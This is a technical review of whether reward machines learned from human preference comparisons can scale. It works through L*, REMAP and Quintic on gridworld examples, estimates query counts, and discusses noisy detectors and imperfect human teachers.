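# Can reward machines learned from human preferences scale beyond toy domains?

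## Reward machines, preferences and what scaling would require

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, to increase the total reward per attempt.

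Engineers can write an agent's reward as a program, or they can train a model to predict which behaviour people prefer. A reward machine is one way to write the program, as a small finite-state machine that rewards the agent according to the order in which events happen. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a format for rewards that people write by hand. Other researchers have since tried to recover such machines from data, and a few have used pairwise preferences, which are answers saying which of two trajectories or event sequences is better, or that they are equal. Most of these preference experiments used small gridworlds, events that the researchers chose themselves, and simulated teachers, which are programs that answer the learner's questions from a known correct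 machine. It is unclear how much of the approach would work outside those conditions.

### A reward that depends on history

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. Office World, a standard test environment for reward machines, is a grid of 12 by 9 cells in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Some cells contain a coffee machine, a mail room, an office or decorations that break when the agent steps on them, and four are marked A to D. In the coffee task, the agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office. Stepping into the office should earn a reward only if the agent has already fetched coffee, but its position on the grid is the same either way. The reward is non-Markovian because it depends on what happened earlier.

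A reward machine handles this by keeping a small record of progress. In the formulation that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call a simple reward machine, the parts are:

- a finite set of machine states U, with an initial state u₀ and possibly some terminal states that end the task;
- a set of propositions P, which are named yes-or-no events or conditions such as "the agent is at the coffee machine";
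- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions now true and gives the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

A labelling function L takes each step the agent makes (old state, action, new state) and outputs the set of propositions that are true. The reward machine receives this set, not the grid itself. Office World has eight propositions, so the machine could in principle receive 2⁸ = 256 different sets. Designers avoid writing 256 rules for each machine state by putting logical formulas on the transitions. For example, the formula "office and no broken decoration" covers 64 of these sets.

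The reward machine for the coffee task needs two working states: u₀, where the agent has no coffee, and u₁, where it has some. Reaching the office from u₁ moves the machine to an accepting state and gives a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration ends the attempt with no reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short trajectory for this task. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back and walks down two cells to the office.

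| Cell | Propositions true | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | none | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| (4, 6) | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| (4, 5) | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| (4, 4) | office | u₁ | accepting | 1 |

The agent stands on cell (4, 6) twice. It should go left the first time and down the second, which a policy based only on the cell cannot do. A policy based on the pair (cell, machine state) can, because the visits are now distinct, (4, 6) with u₀ and (4, 6) with u₁. The reward also becomes Markovian. Stepping from (4, 5) down to (4, 4) gives a reward of 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀, regardless of anything else in the past. The current pair and action also determine the probabilities of the next pair, through the environment's transition probabilities and the machine's transition function. Toro Icarte and colleagues state the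 general result that a policy has the same expected return in the original task as in an ordinary decision process built from these pairs, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies. The state space grows, here from 108 cells to 216 pairs, because the machine has two working states.

A reward machine with finitely many states can reward the third visit to A, but it cannot keep a count that has no upper bound. In automata theory terms, it can distinguish histories only in ways that a regular language can. This is enough to express sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions.

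### The two usual test environments

Toro Icarte and colleagues defined four tasks for Office World: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. The other common environment, Craft World, comes from *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016). In this flat grid, modelled loosely on Minecraft, an agent picks up raw materials and turns them into objects at crafting stations. Andreas and colleagues described each task as a fixed list of subgoals. When Toro Icarte and colleagues rewrote ten of these tasks as reward machines, they removed unnecessary ordering constraints. For example, to make a bridge, the agent may collect iron and wood in either order before using the factory. The longest task, getting a gem, takes five events.

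Both environments are convenient for research because their events are known with certainty. In Office World, "coffee" is true exactly when the agent stands on a coffee cell, and the program that runs the grid already stores that information.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Rewards are usually learned from people without a reward machine. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers used these answers to train a neural reward model, which assigns a number to each observation and action. Adding up the numbers over a clip gives its total score R.

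A formula then turns scores into predicted answers. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item i has a hidden positive strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

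Suppose the network scores clip 1 at 2 and clip 2 at 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual answer. This penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose clip 1, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they chose clip 2. In the second case, the training step will push the two scores closer together or reverse them. A tie counts as half of each answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would produce the same prediction as 2 and 1, because only the difference between the scores matters.

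To correct for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person responds at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95, however far apart the scores are. Their experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. The basic method is still in use. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the same formula and loss as the standard framework for trajectories, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry objective as the most common one for reward models of language-model responses.

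A score that adds up separate steps ignores their order, so it can miss the difference between success and failure in the coffee task. Suppose one agent starts at cell (4, 6), walks left to the coffee machine and back, then walks down to the office and back. A second agent makes the office trip first and the coffee trip second. If both recordings run to the end, they contain the same six pairs of cell and action in a different order. Any network that scores each pair separately must give them equal totals and predict a 50% preference, although only the first agent delivered coffee. More comparisons will not help, because the score has to depend on history. Christiano and colleagues mention one way to do this, which is to use a recurrent network that takes in the whole sequence of observations. Neural reward models can therefore represent ordered tasks too, but a reward machine adds a record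 of progress in a form that people and programs can inspect.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

Much of the work on recovering machines by asking questions descends from L*, an algorithm that Angluin (1987) published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. L* was designed for a simpler machine, the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has finitely many states and only accepts or rejects a sequence. It identifies an unknown DFA through two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the teacher gives the value of one sequence, for instance whether it is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the teacher checks whether a complete proposed machine is correct and, if it is not, must return a counterexample, a sequence that the machine gets wrong. Equivalence queries are necessary because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of membership answers (lecture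 notes, University of Warsaw).

The algorithm stores the answers in an observation table. Rows are sequences that might lead to different states, columns are continuations, and each entry records whether the teacher accepts the row followed by the column. The algorithm treats two rows with identical entries as the same state until it adds a continuation for which their entries differ.

The coffee task, cut down to the two events "coffee" and "office", is small enough to run by hand. The teacher accepts any sequence in which "office" comes at some point after "coffee". L* first queries the empty sequence, "coffee" and "office". All three answers are no, so it proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "coffee, office", and L* adds this sequence and its prefixes to the rows. The empty sequence and "coffee" have received the same answer so far,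 but adding "office" to each gives different answers. In Angluin's terms, the table is not consistent, and L* repairs it by adding a column for "office".

| Sequence so far | Accepted as it stands? | Accepted after a further "office"? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| coffee | no | yes |
| coffee, office | yes | yes |
| office | no | no |
| coffee, coffee | no | yes |
| coffee, office, coffee | yes | yes |
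| coffee, office, office | yes | yes |

The top three rows are all different, and they become the states "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "delivered". The lower four rows show where each remaining event leads. Each matches one of the top three, so the table is closed. An unmatched row would have become a new state. L* proposes this three-state machine and the teacher confirms it. The run takes eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries.

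*Model Learning*, an article on inferring finite-state models from observed behaviour, reports that the most efficient algorithms in use still follow Angluin's learner-teacher setup. The important adaptation for preferences is REMAP, which replaces membership queries with comparisons between two sequences (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023, *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*).

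### What reward machines are supposed to offer

Advocates claim that reward machines have three advantages over a black-box reward. The first is readability. A person can follow the coffee machine on a diagram with a handful of arrows, and Parac and colleagues describe the structure of reward machines as interpretable. The second is that the structure can be checked. A program can test whether two finite-state machines are equivalent on every possible event sequence, as Hsiung and colleagues do with a variant of the Hopcroft-Karp algorithm. The third is sample efficiency. One step in the environment can train the agent for every machine state at once through counterfactual updates. In all the experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, agents that used the machine's structure this way outperformed agents that saw only its current state.

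Each claim is about a machine that is already correct and receives correct propositions. A diagram with an arrow marked "office" is easy to read even if the office detector doesn't work.

### Five demands of scaling

A method that works on the coffee task could still fail with more machine states, more propositions, unreliable detectors, unreliable human answers, or realistic environments. These challenges are unrelated, so handling one is weak evidence that the method can handle the others.

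The number of states in a reward machine grows quickly with the number of subtasks when they can be done in any order. Delivering coffee alone takes two working states, and delivering coffee and mail in either order takes four, because the machine must distinguish every combination of items already collected. Ten such items would take 1,024. Larger machines are also harder to learn. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) look for the smallest machine that fits a record of past attempts, without questioning a teacher. Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They use highly optimised logic solvers, but report that even these do not scale to large problems. L* avoids this difficulty by choosing its own questions, but it needs a teacher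 to answer them.

The number of questions depends heavily on how many propositions there are. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* show that L* needs at most m²(1 + k) membership queries to fill its table, where m is the number of states and k the number of different inputs. That is 27 queries for three states and the two events above. It is 2,313 if the inputs are all 256 sets of Office World propositions, and each additional proposition roughly doubles that number. These are worst-case figures, and many of the 256 sets can never occur on the grid because the agent occupies one cell at a time, but a learner that does not know this in advance still has to allow for them. People also have to choose the propositions and supply their grounding, the connection between each proposition and the observations that make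 it true. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the case where both the machine and the labelling function are unknown, which is closer to the situation of someone starting on a new task.

Even well-chosen propositions need detectors, and outside a gridworld detectors make mistakes. In the coffee trajectory above, a single missed detection at cell (3, 6) would leave the machine in u₀ to the end, and the agent would receive no reward for a correct delivery. If that detection succeeded but the detector falsely reported "office" one step later, the agent would be rewarded for a delivery that never took place. Errors are more likely in longer tasks. If each of five required events has an independent 80% chance of correct detection, the chance of detecting all five correctly is about 33%. Such errors disrupt the agent's training and corrupt the examples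 from which a program would learn the machine. Parac and colleagues regard the assumption of a perfect labelling function as a key limitation of most earlier work.

Human judgements may also be wrong or disputed even when the events are clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that preference labels are not ground truth and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some disagreement, and contradictory answers only pull a predicted probability towards the middle. L* makes no allowance for wrong answers. Suppose that in the run above the teacher wrongly rejects "coffee, coffee, office". The row for "coffee, coffee" then matches the empty row, and L* proposes a machine in which collecting a second coffee cancels the first. A careful teacher could object at the equivalence query, but the objection would contradict an answer that the algorithm has already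 recorded as fact. Hsiung and colleagues likewise assume a consistent teacher and leave inconsistency to future work. Equivalence queries are also much harder for a person to answer than comparisons, since the person has to examine a whole machine and produce a sequence on which it fails.

People probably think first of realistic environments when they consider what scaling would require, and part of that requirement has already been met. Toro Icarte and colleagues used reward machines to train a simulated running robot with six joints, whose positions and forces vary continuously. One task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With counterfactual updates, the robot averaged nine laps by the end of training, while the same learning algorithm without them was no better than random after 30 million steps. So continuous movement does not prevent an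 agent from using a reward machine. But the researchers wrote this machine themselves, and its events depended on the robot's location, which the simulator supplies exactly. In a harder test, the machine would be learned from people's comparisons, and its events would be detected in camera images or in the text that a language-model agent reads and writes.

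## REMAP: recovering a whole reward machine from comparisons

L* can fill its table with values because the teacher tells it whether each sequence is acceptable. When a person only compares sequences, for example by preferring "coffee, office" to "office, coffee", the learner knows which sequence is worth more but not what either one is worth. REMAP, which Hsiung and colleagues first posted in 2023 and presented at the verification conference CAV in 2025, therefore fills the table with unknowns and works out their values later. Most earlier algorithms for learning reward machines had to observe rewards while the agent acted in its environment. REMAP observes no rewards and instead puts preference queries and equivalence queries to a teacher, then returns a whole machine with states, transitions and rewards.

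### How the algorithm works

REMAP learns a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with an output attached to each state. A reward machine is a Mealy machine, which attaches outputs to transitions, but a program can convert one kind into the other. Versions of L* for both kinds already existed, as *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) recounts. REMAP's new element is the preference query.

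The worth of a sequence s is f(s), the output of the state that the machine reaches at the end of s. A preference query gives the teacher two sequences, s and t, and the answer is f(s) > f(t), f(s) < f(t) or f(s) = f(t). Teacher and learner both know in advance the full list of inputs and the full list of possible outputs. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. REMAP sets up a table like that of L*, with sequences as rows and continuations as columns. Each row followed by a column spells out one sequence, and every new sequence gets its own unknown.
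2. It ranks the new sequences by randomised quicksort. The algorithm picks one sequence at random, the teacher compares the others with it, and REMAP splits them into worse, equal and better groups and repeats the process inside the groups. It then merges the result into the ranking it already has.
3. Wherever the teacher called two sequences equal, REMAP replaces their two unknowns with one. Hsiung and colleagues call this step unification.
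4. It checks whether the table is closed and consistent, as L* does. If not, it adds a row or a column and goes back to step 2.
5. It reads the states and transitions off the rows. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, picks outputs that fit the ranking.
6. It puts the finished machine to the teacher in an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its correct output. REMAP adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the rows, records the output and continues.

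The later steps depend on the merging in step 3 because L* treats rows with identical entries as the same state. If every entry were a different unknown, no two rows would match, and L* would treat each row as a new state. After merging, the table contains at most as many different unknowns as there are possible outputs.

In step 5, the solver may have to guess. If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the table so far contains two unknowns with x < y, the pair could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. The solver picks one of these, and the output that comes with a counterexample may correct it. Once the table contains three different unknowns, the ranking alone determines every value.

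### A run with two letters

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a machine that reads the letters a and b. It outputs 1 for any number of a's followed by a single b, and 0 for every other sequence. If a means that nothing happens and b means that some event happens, this corresponds to a very simple reward machine in which the agent earns 1 when the event first happens, and then the task is over.

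REMAP begins with three sequences: the empty one, "a" and "b". The teacher ranks the first two equal and "b" higher, so REMAP gives the first two the same unknown output, x, and gives "b" the output y, with x < y. The row for "b" matches no existing state, so the table is not closed. REMAP makes "b" a state and adds its extensions "ba" and "bb", which both have output x. The table is now closed and consistent, with two states. The only possible outputs are 0 and 1, so x is 0 and y is 1.

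The proposed machine returns to its initial state after "ba", so it outputs 1 again after "bab". The teacher rejects the machine and gives "bab" as the counterexample, with 0 as the correct output. REMAP adds "ba" and "bab" to the upper rows. The empty sequence and "ba" both have the entry x, but appending "b" leads to y from the empty sequence and to x from "ba". REMAP fixes this inconsistency by adding a column for "b".

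| Sequence so far | Output as it stands | Output after a further "b" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | x | y |
| b | y | x |
| ba | x | x |
| bab | x | x |
| a | x | y |
| bb | x | x |
| baa | x | x |
| baba | x | x |
| babb | x | x |

The top four rows contain three different patterns, which become the states "not yet", "just happened" and "over". The other five rows show where the remaining inputs lead. REMAP proposes this three-state machine and the teacher confirms it.

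The finished table covers 14 different sequences, so L* would have asked 14 membership queries to fill it. REMAP needs at least 13 comparisons to link them all in one ranking, and it also received the output for "bab". In an example this small, comparisons save the teacher few if any questions. Their supposed advantage is that each answer is easier to give.

### What the proofs guarantee

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always stops and returns the smallest correct machine if the teacher answers correctly. REMAP starts with one state and no known outputs, and every rejected machine leads either to the correct output for one more unknown or to at least one more state. If the true machine has n states and |O| possible outputs, REMAP therefore stops after at most n + |O| − 1 equivalence queries. In the two-letter example, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 queries, and the run took two.

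The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. The table holds on the order of mn² sequences, and sorting N sequences takes on the order of N ln N comparisons. This formula treats the number of possible inputs as a constant, so it doesn't show how adding propositions increases the number of comparisons.

These results assume that the teacher can check a whole machine exactly. For cases where teacher and learner have no common format for machines, Hsiung and colleagues offer a version based on sampling. The teacher draws random sequences, runs each through the proposed machine and looks for a wrong output. The guarantee becomes probabilistic. With probability at least 1 − d, the final machine is wrong on at most a fraction ε of sequences drawn from the same distribution. For this, the k-th equivalence query needs at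 least

(1/ε) × (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

samples, rounded up. With ε and d both at 0.05, that is 74 samples for the first equivalence query and 144 for the sixth. A machine with five states and two outputs may need all six, or 654 samples altogether.

With sampling, the teacher doesn't have to examine a diagram, but it still has to know the correct output value for each sampled sequence to find a wrong one. A person in this role would be answering hundreds of membership queries, the questions that comparisons were supposed to replace.

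### The experiments

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on the reward machines for 14 gridworld tasks, four from Office World and ten from Craft World, with 100 runs per machine. The version with exact equivalence queries recovered the right machine in every run. The proofs guarantee this, so the result mainly confirms that the program works.

The sampling version could fail, so its results are more informative. The teacher drew sequences with an average length of five, choosing each input uniformly at random. The researchers measured how often the learned machine was correct on every sequence in a large test set. They also trained agents on the learned and true machines and measured regret, the difference in average reward per step. As the teacher checked more samples per equivalence query, the share of fully correct machines approached 1 and regret approached 0 on all 14 tasks. The detailed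 plots cover six of the Craft World tasks, with 25 to 500 samples per query.

The test set was stricter than the teacher's own checks. It contained about 35,000 sequences for each of the simpler tasks and between 1.4 million and 24.6 million for each of those six Craft World tasks. Besides random sequences, it included many that followed the true machine's transitions. Random sequences seldom get far into a long task, so a machine with a mistake near the end could pass many random checks. For example, if the teacher drew inputs from all 256 sets of Office World propositions, half of them would include a broken decoration, so only one in 32 five-step sequences would avoid ending the attempt early. The researchers could build a better test because they already had the correct machine, which a user trying to discover it would not have.

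They also counted comparisons. For the exact version, the number of comparisons C followed

C = 0.2114 N ln N

very closely, where N is the number of different sequences in the final table (R² = 0.993). The sampling version tended to need more. An algorithm based on L* would ask exactly N membership queries. At N = 3,000 the formula gives about 1.7 comparisons per sequence, so ranking costs less than twice as many questions as asking for values. Ties probably explain the low figure, since a machine with few outputs puts most sequences on the same level. The formula does not work for small tables. For the 14 sequences of the two-letter example it gives about eight comparisons, fewer than the 13 needed to link them, and it stays below the minimum of N − 1 until N reaches about 109.

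### Does REMAP scale to large automata?

Hsiung and colleagues write in their abstract that their results indicate REMAP "scales to large automata", and some of the evidence supports this. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the table. The solver's problem also stays small, because merging leaves no more unknowns than there are outputs, however many sequences the table contains. REMAP thereby avoids the NP-complete search that Xu and colleagues face when they fit a machine to a fixed record of attempts.

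But "large" is relative. In additional tests on machines built from regular expressions, such as the two-letter example, the biggest machine in the termination plots had 14 states. Research on active learning with other kinds of query uses harder tests. For instance, the University of Twente's *Paper accepted at CAV'26* (2026) reports that a recent algorithm for learning DFAs that separate two languages beat earlier learners on industrial benchmarks as well as random ones.

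The more serious difficulty is the size of the table. The proof of the query limit contains a bound on N:

N ≤ (n + m(n + |O| − 1)) × (1 + 2ᵖ) × n

Here p is the number of propositions. The search for states contributes at most n rows, and each of the n + |O| − 1 possible counterexamples can add at most m more. Every row also needs an extension for each of the 2ᵖ sets of propositions, which gives the factor 1 + 2ᵖ. The table has at most n columns.

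For a machine with five states and two outputs, and counterexamples of at most five steps, the first bracket is 5 + 5 × 6 = 35. The table below gives the result of putting the resulting bound into the fitted formula, along with the time a person would need at five seconds per answer.

| Propositions | Possible inputs | Sequences, at most | Comparisons from the fit | Hours at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
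| 2 | 4 | 875 | about 1,300 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,975 | about 5,000 | 7 |
| 6 | 64 | 11,375 | about 22,000 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 44,975 | about 102,000 | 141 |

Doubling the propositions from four to eight multiplies the comparisons by about 20, even though the machine still has five states. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine a worst-case table size with a formula fitted to particular gridworld tasks. Real tables can be far smaller. In the two-letter example, the run used 14 sequences, compared with a bound of 135.

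REMAP also needs a minimum number of comparisons, even in the best case. Its table must have a row for each state and a row for every input that can follow it, which makes at least n × 2ᵖ + 1 different sequences for n states and p propositions. With five states, that is 81 sequences for four propositions and 1,281 for eight, so eight propositions require at least 1,280 comparisons. The number of states can itself grow exponentially when subtasks may happen in any order.

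A designer who rules out impossible combinations of events needs far fewer inputs. In Office World nine are enough, one for each of the eight events and one for when none occurs. In the example above, the bound falls from 44,975 sequences to 1,750 and the estimate from 102,000 comparisons to about 2,800. But establishing which events can coincide is much harder with a camera that sees several objects at once than in a grid.

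Learning conditions instead of individual inputs would be a more general remedy. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) adapts the L* table to machines whose transitions carry conditions that can each cover many inputs. L* normally requires a finite list of inputs, and *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata over Rational Numbers* (Gaete, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to infinitely many. The number of queries its algorithm needs to learn each condition is at most proportional to the size of the condition's written form. This kind of method could in principle learn "office and no broken decoration" as one rule instead of asking about 64 sets separately. Neither algorithm learns from comparisons, so someone would still have to combine them with REMAP's table of unknowns.

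### What the simulated teacher supplies

A simulated teacher answered every question in these experiments. It compared two sequences by running both through the correct machine and comparing the outputs. Hsiung and colleagues motivate their method with research suggesting that people find comparisons easier than numerical scores, but their experiments do not test whether people can make the comparisons that REMAP requires. The simulated teacher is also perfectly consistent, but a person might report a tie by mistake, and a single mistaken tie would merge two unknowns that should stay separate.

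The teacher provides numbers as well as comparisons. Each counterexample comes with its correct output, and the proofs rely on this. The five-state machine above would involve at most six such numbers, but the teacher must be able to put a number on a sequence. The ranking alone would not be enough, because two machines that rank every sequence identically can lead to different behaviour. For example, an agent might have time for either three small jobs or one large one. If each small job earns 1, the agent should do the large job when it earns 10 but the small ones when it earns 2.

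The teacher also has to find counterexamples, though in games a search can do part of this work. *PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues) extends L* to learn game policies from a program that encodes preferences. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations, to find moves that the program ranks above those of the current machine. The method produces a policy rather than a reward machine, but a similar search could help a person check a reward machine in a simulator.

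#### Last outputs and total rewards

REMAP's comparisons are also unusual because the teacher considers only the last output of each sequence. People comparing two recordings of an agent would probably judge the whole attempt. In the two-letter example, "b" earns 1 for the event, and "ba" earns the same 1 and then 0 for the next step. The totals are equal, so most people would presumably call the two attempts equally good, but REMAP requires the teacher to prefer "b" because its last output is higher.

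Suppose a person did judge sequences by their total reward. Every sequence containing a b would then be worth 1 and every other sequence 0. A machine with two states fits these answers, and its output stays at 1 after the first b. Used as a reward machine, it would keep rewarding the agent at every later step. An engineer who noticed the mix-up could recover the true rewards by subtracting each total from the next. That fails for tasks such as patrolling, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each lap, because the total can rise without limit and a machine with finitely many states has only finitely many outputs.

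#### Sequences that nobody can film

Because REMAP generates the sequences to be compared, its queries can include events that the environment cannot produce. In the coffee task, some sequences would have "office" directly after "coffee", although the agent in the earlier trajectory needed three steps to get from one to the other. With every set of propositions as a possible input, other sequences would put the agent in the mail room and the office at once. The simulated teacher can easily answer these queries because it only has to run a list of symbols through a machine. A person would have to judge written lists, since there could be no video of these events to watch.

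In six of the ten hand-written Craft World reward machines, Hsiung and colleagues found states with one rule for event a and another for event b, but nothing to specify what happened when both occurred together. They had to add states to cover this case before the teacher could use the machines. The gap is probably harmless on a grid where the agent visits one cell at a time, but a learner that asks about every combination of events will encounter it.

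Using recorded behaviour would avoid asking the teacher about impossible sequences. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that preferences could come from data, for example by ranking drivers' reactions to debris on the road by how often each appears in dashcam footage. REMAP would have trouble using such a collection, because the sequences it needs may be missing and it could not ask for new comparisons. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) studies learning from a fixed set of comparisons. It shows that deciding whether a machine below a given size fits the set is NP-complete. Its algorithm finds the smallest correct machine if the comparisons form a "characteristic sample", one informative enough to identify that machine. The paper analyses a robot motion-planning problem in detail.

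### Comparing whole sequences: the Quintic algorithm

In November 2024 the same three researchers published a more general algorithm, Quintic, in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024). It learns quantitative automata, which combine the outputs along a sequence into a single number. The paper considers four ways of combining them: adding them, adding them with a discount for later steps, multiplying them, or using only the last one, as REMAP does. With the first two, the teacher compares total or discounted rewards, which is much closer to how a person would judge an attempt.

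The change makes learning harder, because the table still needs the reward of each step. Suppose one sequence's total rises from 5 to 7 on its last step, so that step earned 2. A second sequence has a total of 2 before its last step, and its total afterwards could be 3, 4 or 5.

| Second sequence's total after its last step | Reward for that step | Compared with the first sequence's last reward of 2 |
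|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | smaller |
| 4 | 2 | equal |
| 5 | 3 | larger |

In all three cases, the teacher answers that the first sequence is better before and after the last step, and that both sequences improve with that step. The learner therefore cannot determine from these comparisons whether to merge the two unknowns. Under REMAP's rule, it can always determine this by comparing the last outputs directly.

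In such cases, Quintic makes a conjecture. Its solver looks for values that satisfy all the answers so far while making as many uncertain pairs equal as possible, since more ties usually mean fewer states. Quintic then builds a machine from these values and tests it with equivalence queries. If the conjecture fails, it backtracks and tries another. It limits the number of successive conjectures and raises the limit only after exhausting the shorter chains. This search provably covers all possible machines and ends with the smallest correct one.

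Quintic also accepts weaker feedback, where the teacher says that the proposed value of a counterexample is wrong without giving the correct value. For example, a person could say that an attempt isn't worth 3 without knowing what it is worth.

In the experiments, Quintic learned all 25 target machines under each of the four rules, with 100 runs per machine for each combination of settings. On average, it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP, and it spent more time in the solver for all but trivial targets. Discounted sums and products were the hardest. For some discounted-sum targets, the solver had to consider a thousand or more uncertain pairs. Weak feedback tended to increase solver time further but did not consistently lead to more conjectures.

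Removing parts of Quintic showed how much it depends on guidance. Without the limit on successive conjectures, it never finished on some targets that multiply outputs. When it stopped adding counterexamples to the table, some targets took too much memory to learn. This matters in practice because counterexamples are the hardest thing to get from a person. Quintic may also need many more of them than REMAP does, because it tests every assignment of outputs that still fits each proposed structure, and each test is another equivalence query.

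Quintic thus relaxes two of REMAP's assumptions, that comparisons concern only the last output and that counterexamples come with correct values, but the learner has to know in advance which rule the teacher uses to combine rewards. A person who cares about the total but gives extra weight to a good ending would not fit any of the four rules. Quintic still chooses its own sequences, including ones the environment may never produce. The teacher in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments was again a program. It checked proposed machines exactly, and its answers were always consistent.

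## Mixed questions and wrong answers: what human teachers change

REMAP and Quintic rely on comparisons until they have a complete machine to propose, and both assume a teacher who never makes a mistake. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner also ask membership queries, which the teacher answers with the label "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The method learns a DFA rather than a reward machine, and it can recover from some wrong answers.

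Shah and colleagues mix the two kinds of question because they expect people to compare sequences more accurately than they label them, although each comparison carries less information. Two of the three studies they cite on accuracy, from medical imaging and developmental research, set comparisons against rating scales, which may be harder to use than a plain yes or no. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, users taught a robot the cup-and-ball game through different kinds of feedback, and the preference-based system learned faster. A follow-up study traced the difference to the users' performance.

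### What a comparison rules out

Write φ(x) = 1 if a sequence x is acceptable and φ(x) = 0 if it is not. A teacher's preferences are membership-respecting if, whenever the teacher ranks y at least as high as x, φ(x) ≤ φ(y). In other words, an acceptable sequence always ranks above an unacceptable one if the teacher can compare them at all. The teacher may still prefer one acceptable sequence to another, or one failure to another. Each answer excludes some combinations of labels:

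| Teacher's answer | Combinations it rules out |
|---|---|
| y is better | x acceptable and y unacceptable |
| x is better | y acceptable and x unacceptable |
| equal | both of the above |
| incomparable | none |

The membership-respecting rule is a weaker interpretation of a preference than REMAP's, and probably a more realistic one. In the coffee task, suppose one agent fetches coffee and stops while another does nothing. Both have failed, but many people would prefer the first. REMAP would then need a higher output for "coffee" than for the empty sequence, and a higher one still for "coffee, office". No machine can fit these three levels when the only outputs are 0 and 1. Under the membership-respecting rule, the same answers cause no conflict.

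A comparison can also rule out one of two candidate machines without any label. If one candidate accepts only "coffee, office" and another accepts only "office, coffee", a preference for the first sequence eliminates the second candidate.

To find machines that fit the answers, Shah and colleagues use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a constraint solver for yes-or-no variables. For a machine with k states, the variable x(v, i) is true if sequence v ends in state i, and z(i) is true if state i accepts. When the teacher prefers v to w, the learner adds this condition for every pair of states i and j:

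(x(w, j) and x(v, i)) ⟹ (z(j) ⟹ z(i))

If the worse sequence ends in state j and the better one in state i, then i must accept whenever j does. One comparison adds k² such conditions, although the k conditions where i and j are the same state hold automatically. The learner looks for the smallest machine that fits, which again requires the kind of difficult search that REMAP avoids.

### Choosing the next question by cost

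The user sets a cost a for each label and a cost b for each comparison, and the total cost is

a × (number of labels) + b × (number of comparisons).

At each step, the learner takes two machines that fit the answers so far and collects up to four sequences that tell them apart. From these it picks one label question and one comparison, each chosen to leave as few candidates as possible in the worst case. It then scores both questions by

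loss = (cost of the question / the larger of a and b) × (share of candidates left).

Suppose a label takes 4 units of effort and a comparison takes 1, which scale to 1 and 0.25. A label that halves the candidates has a loss of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A comparison that leaves 80% of them has a loss of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so it looks like the better choice.

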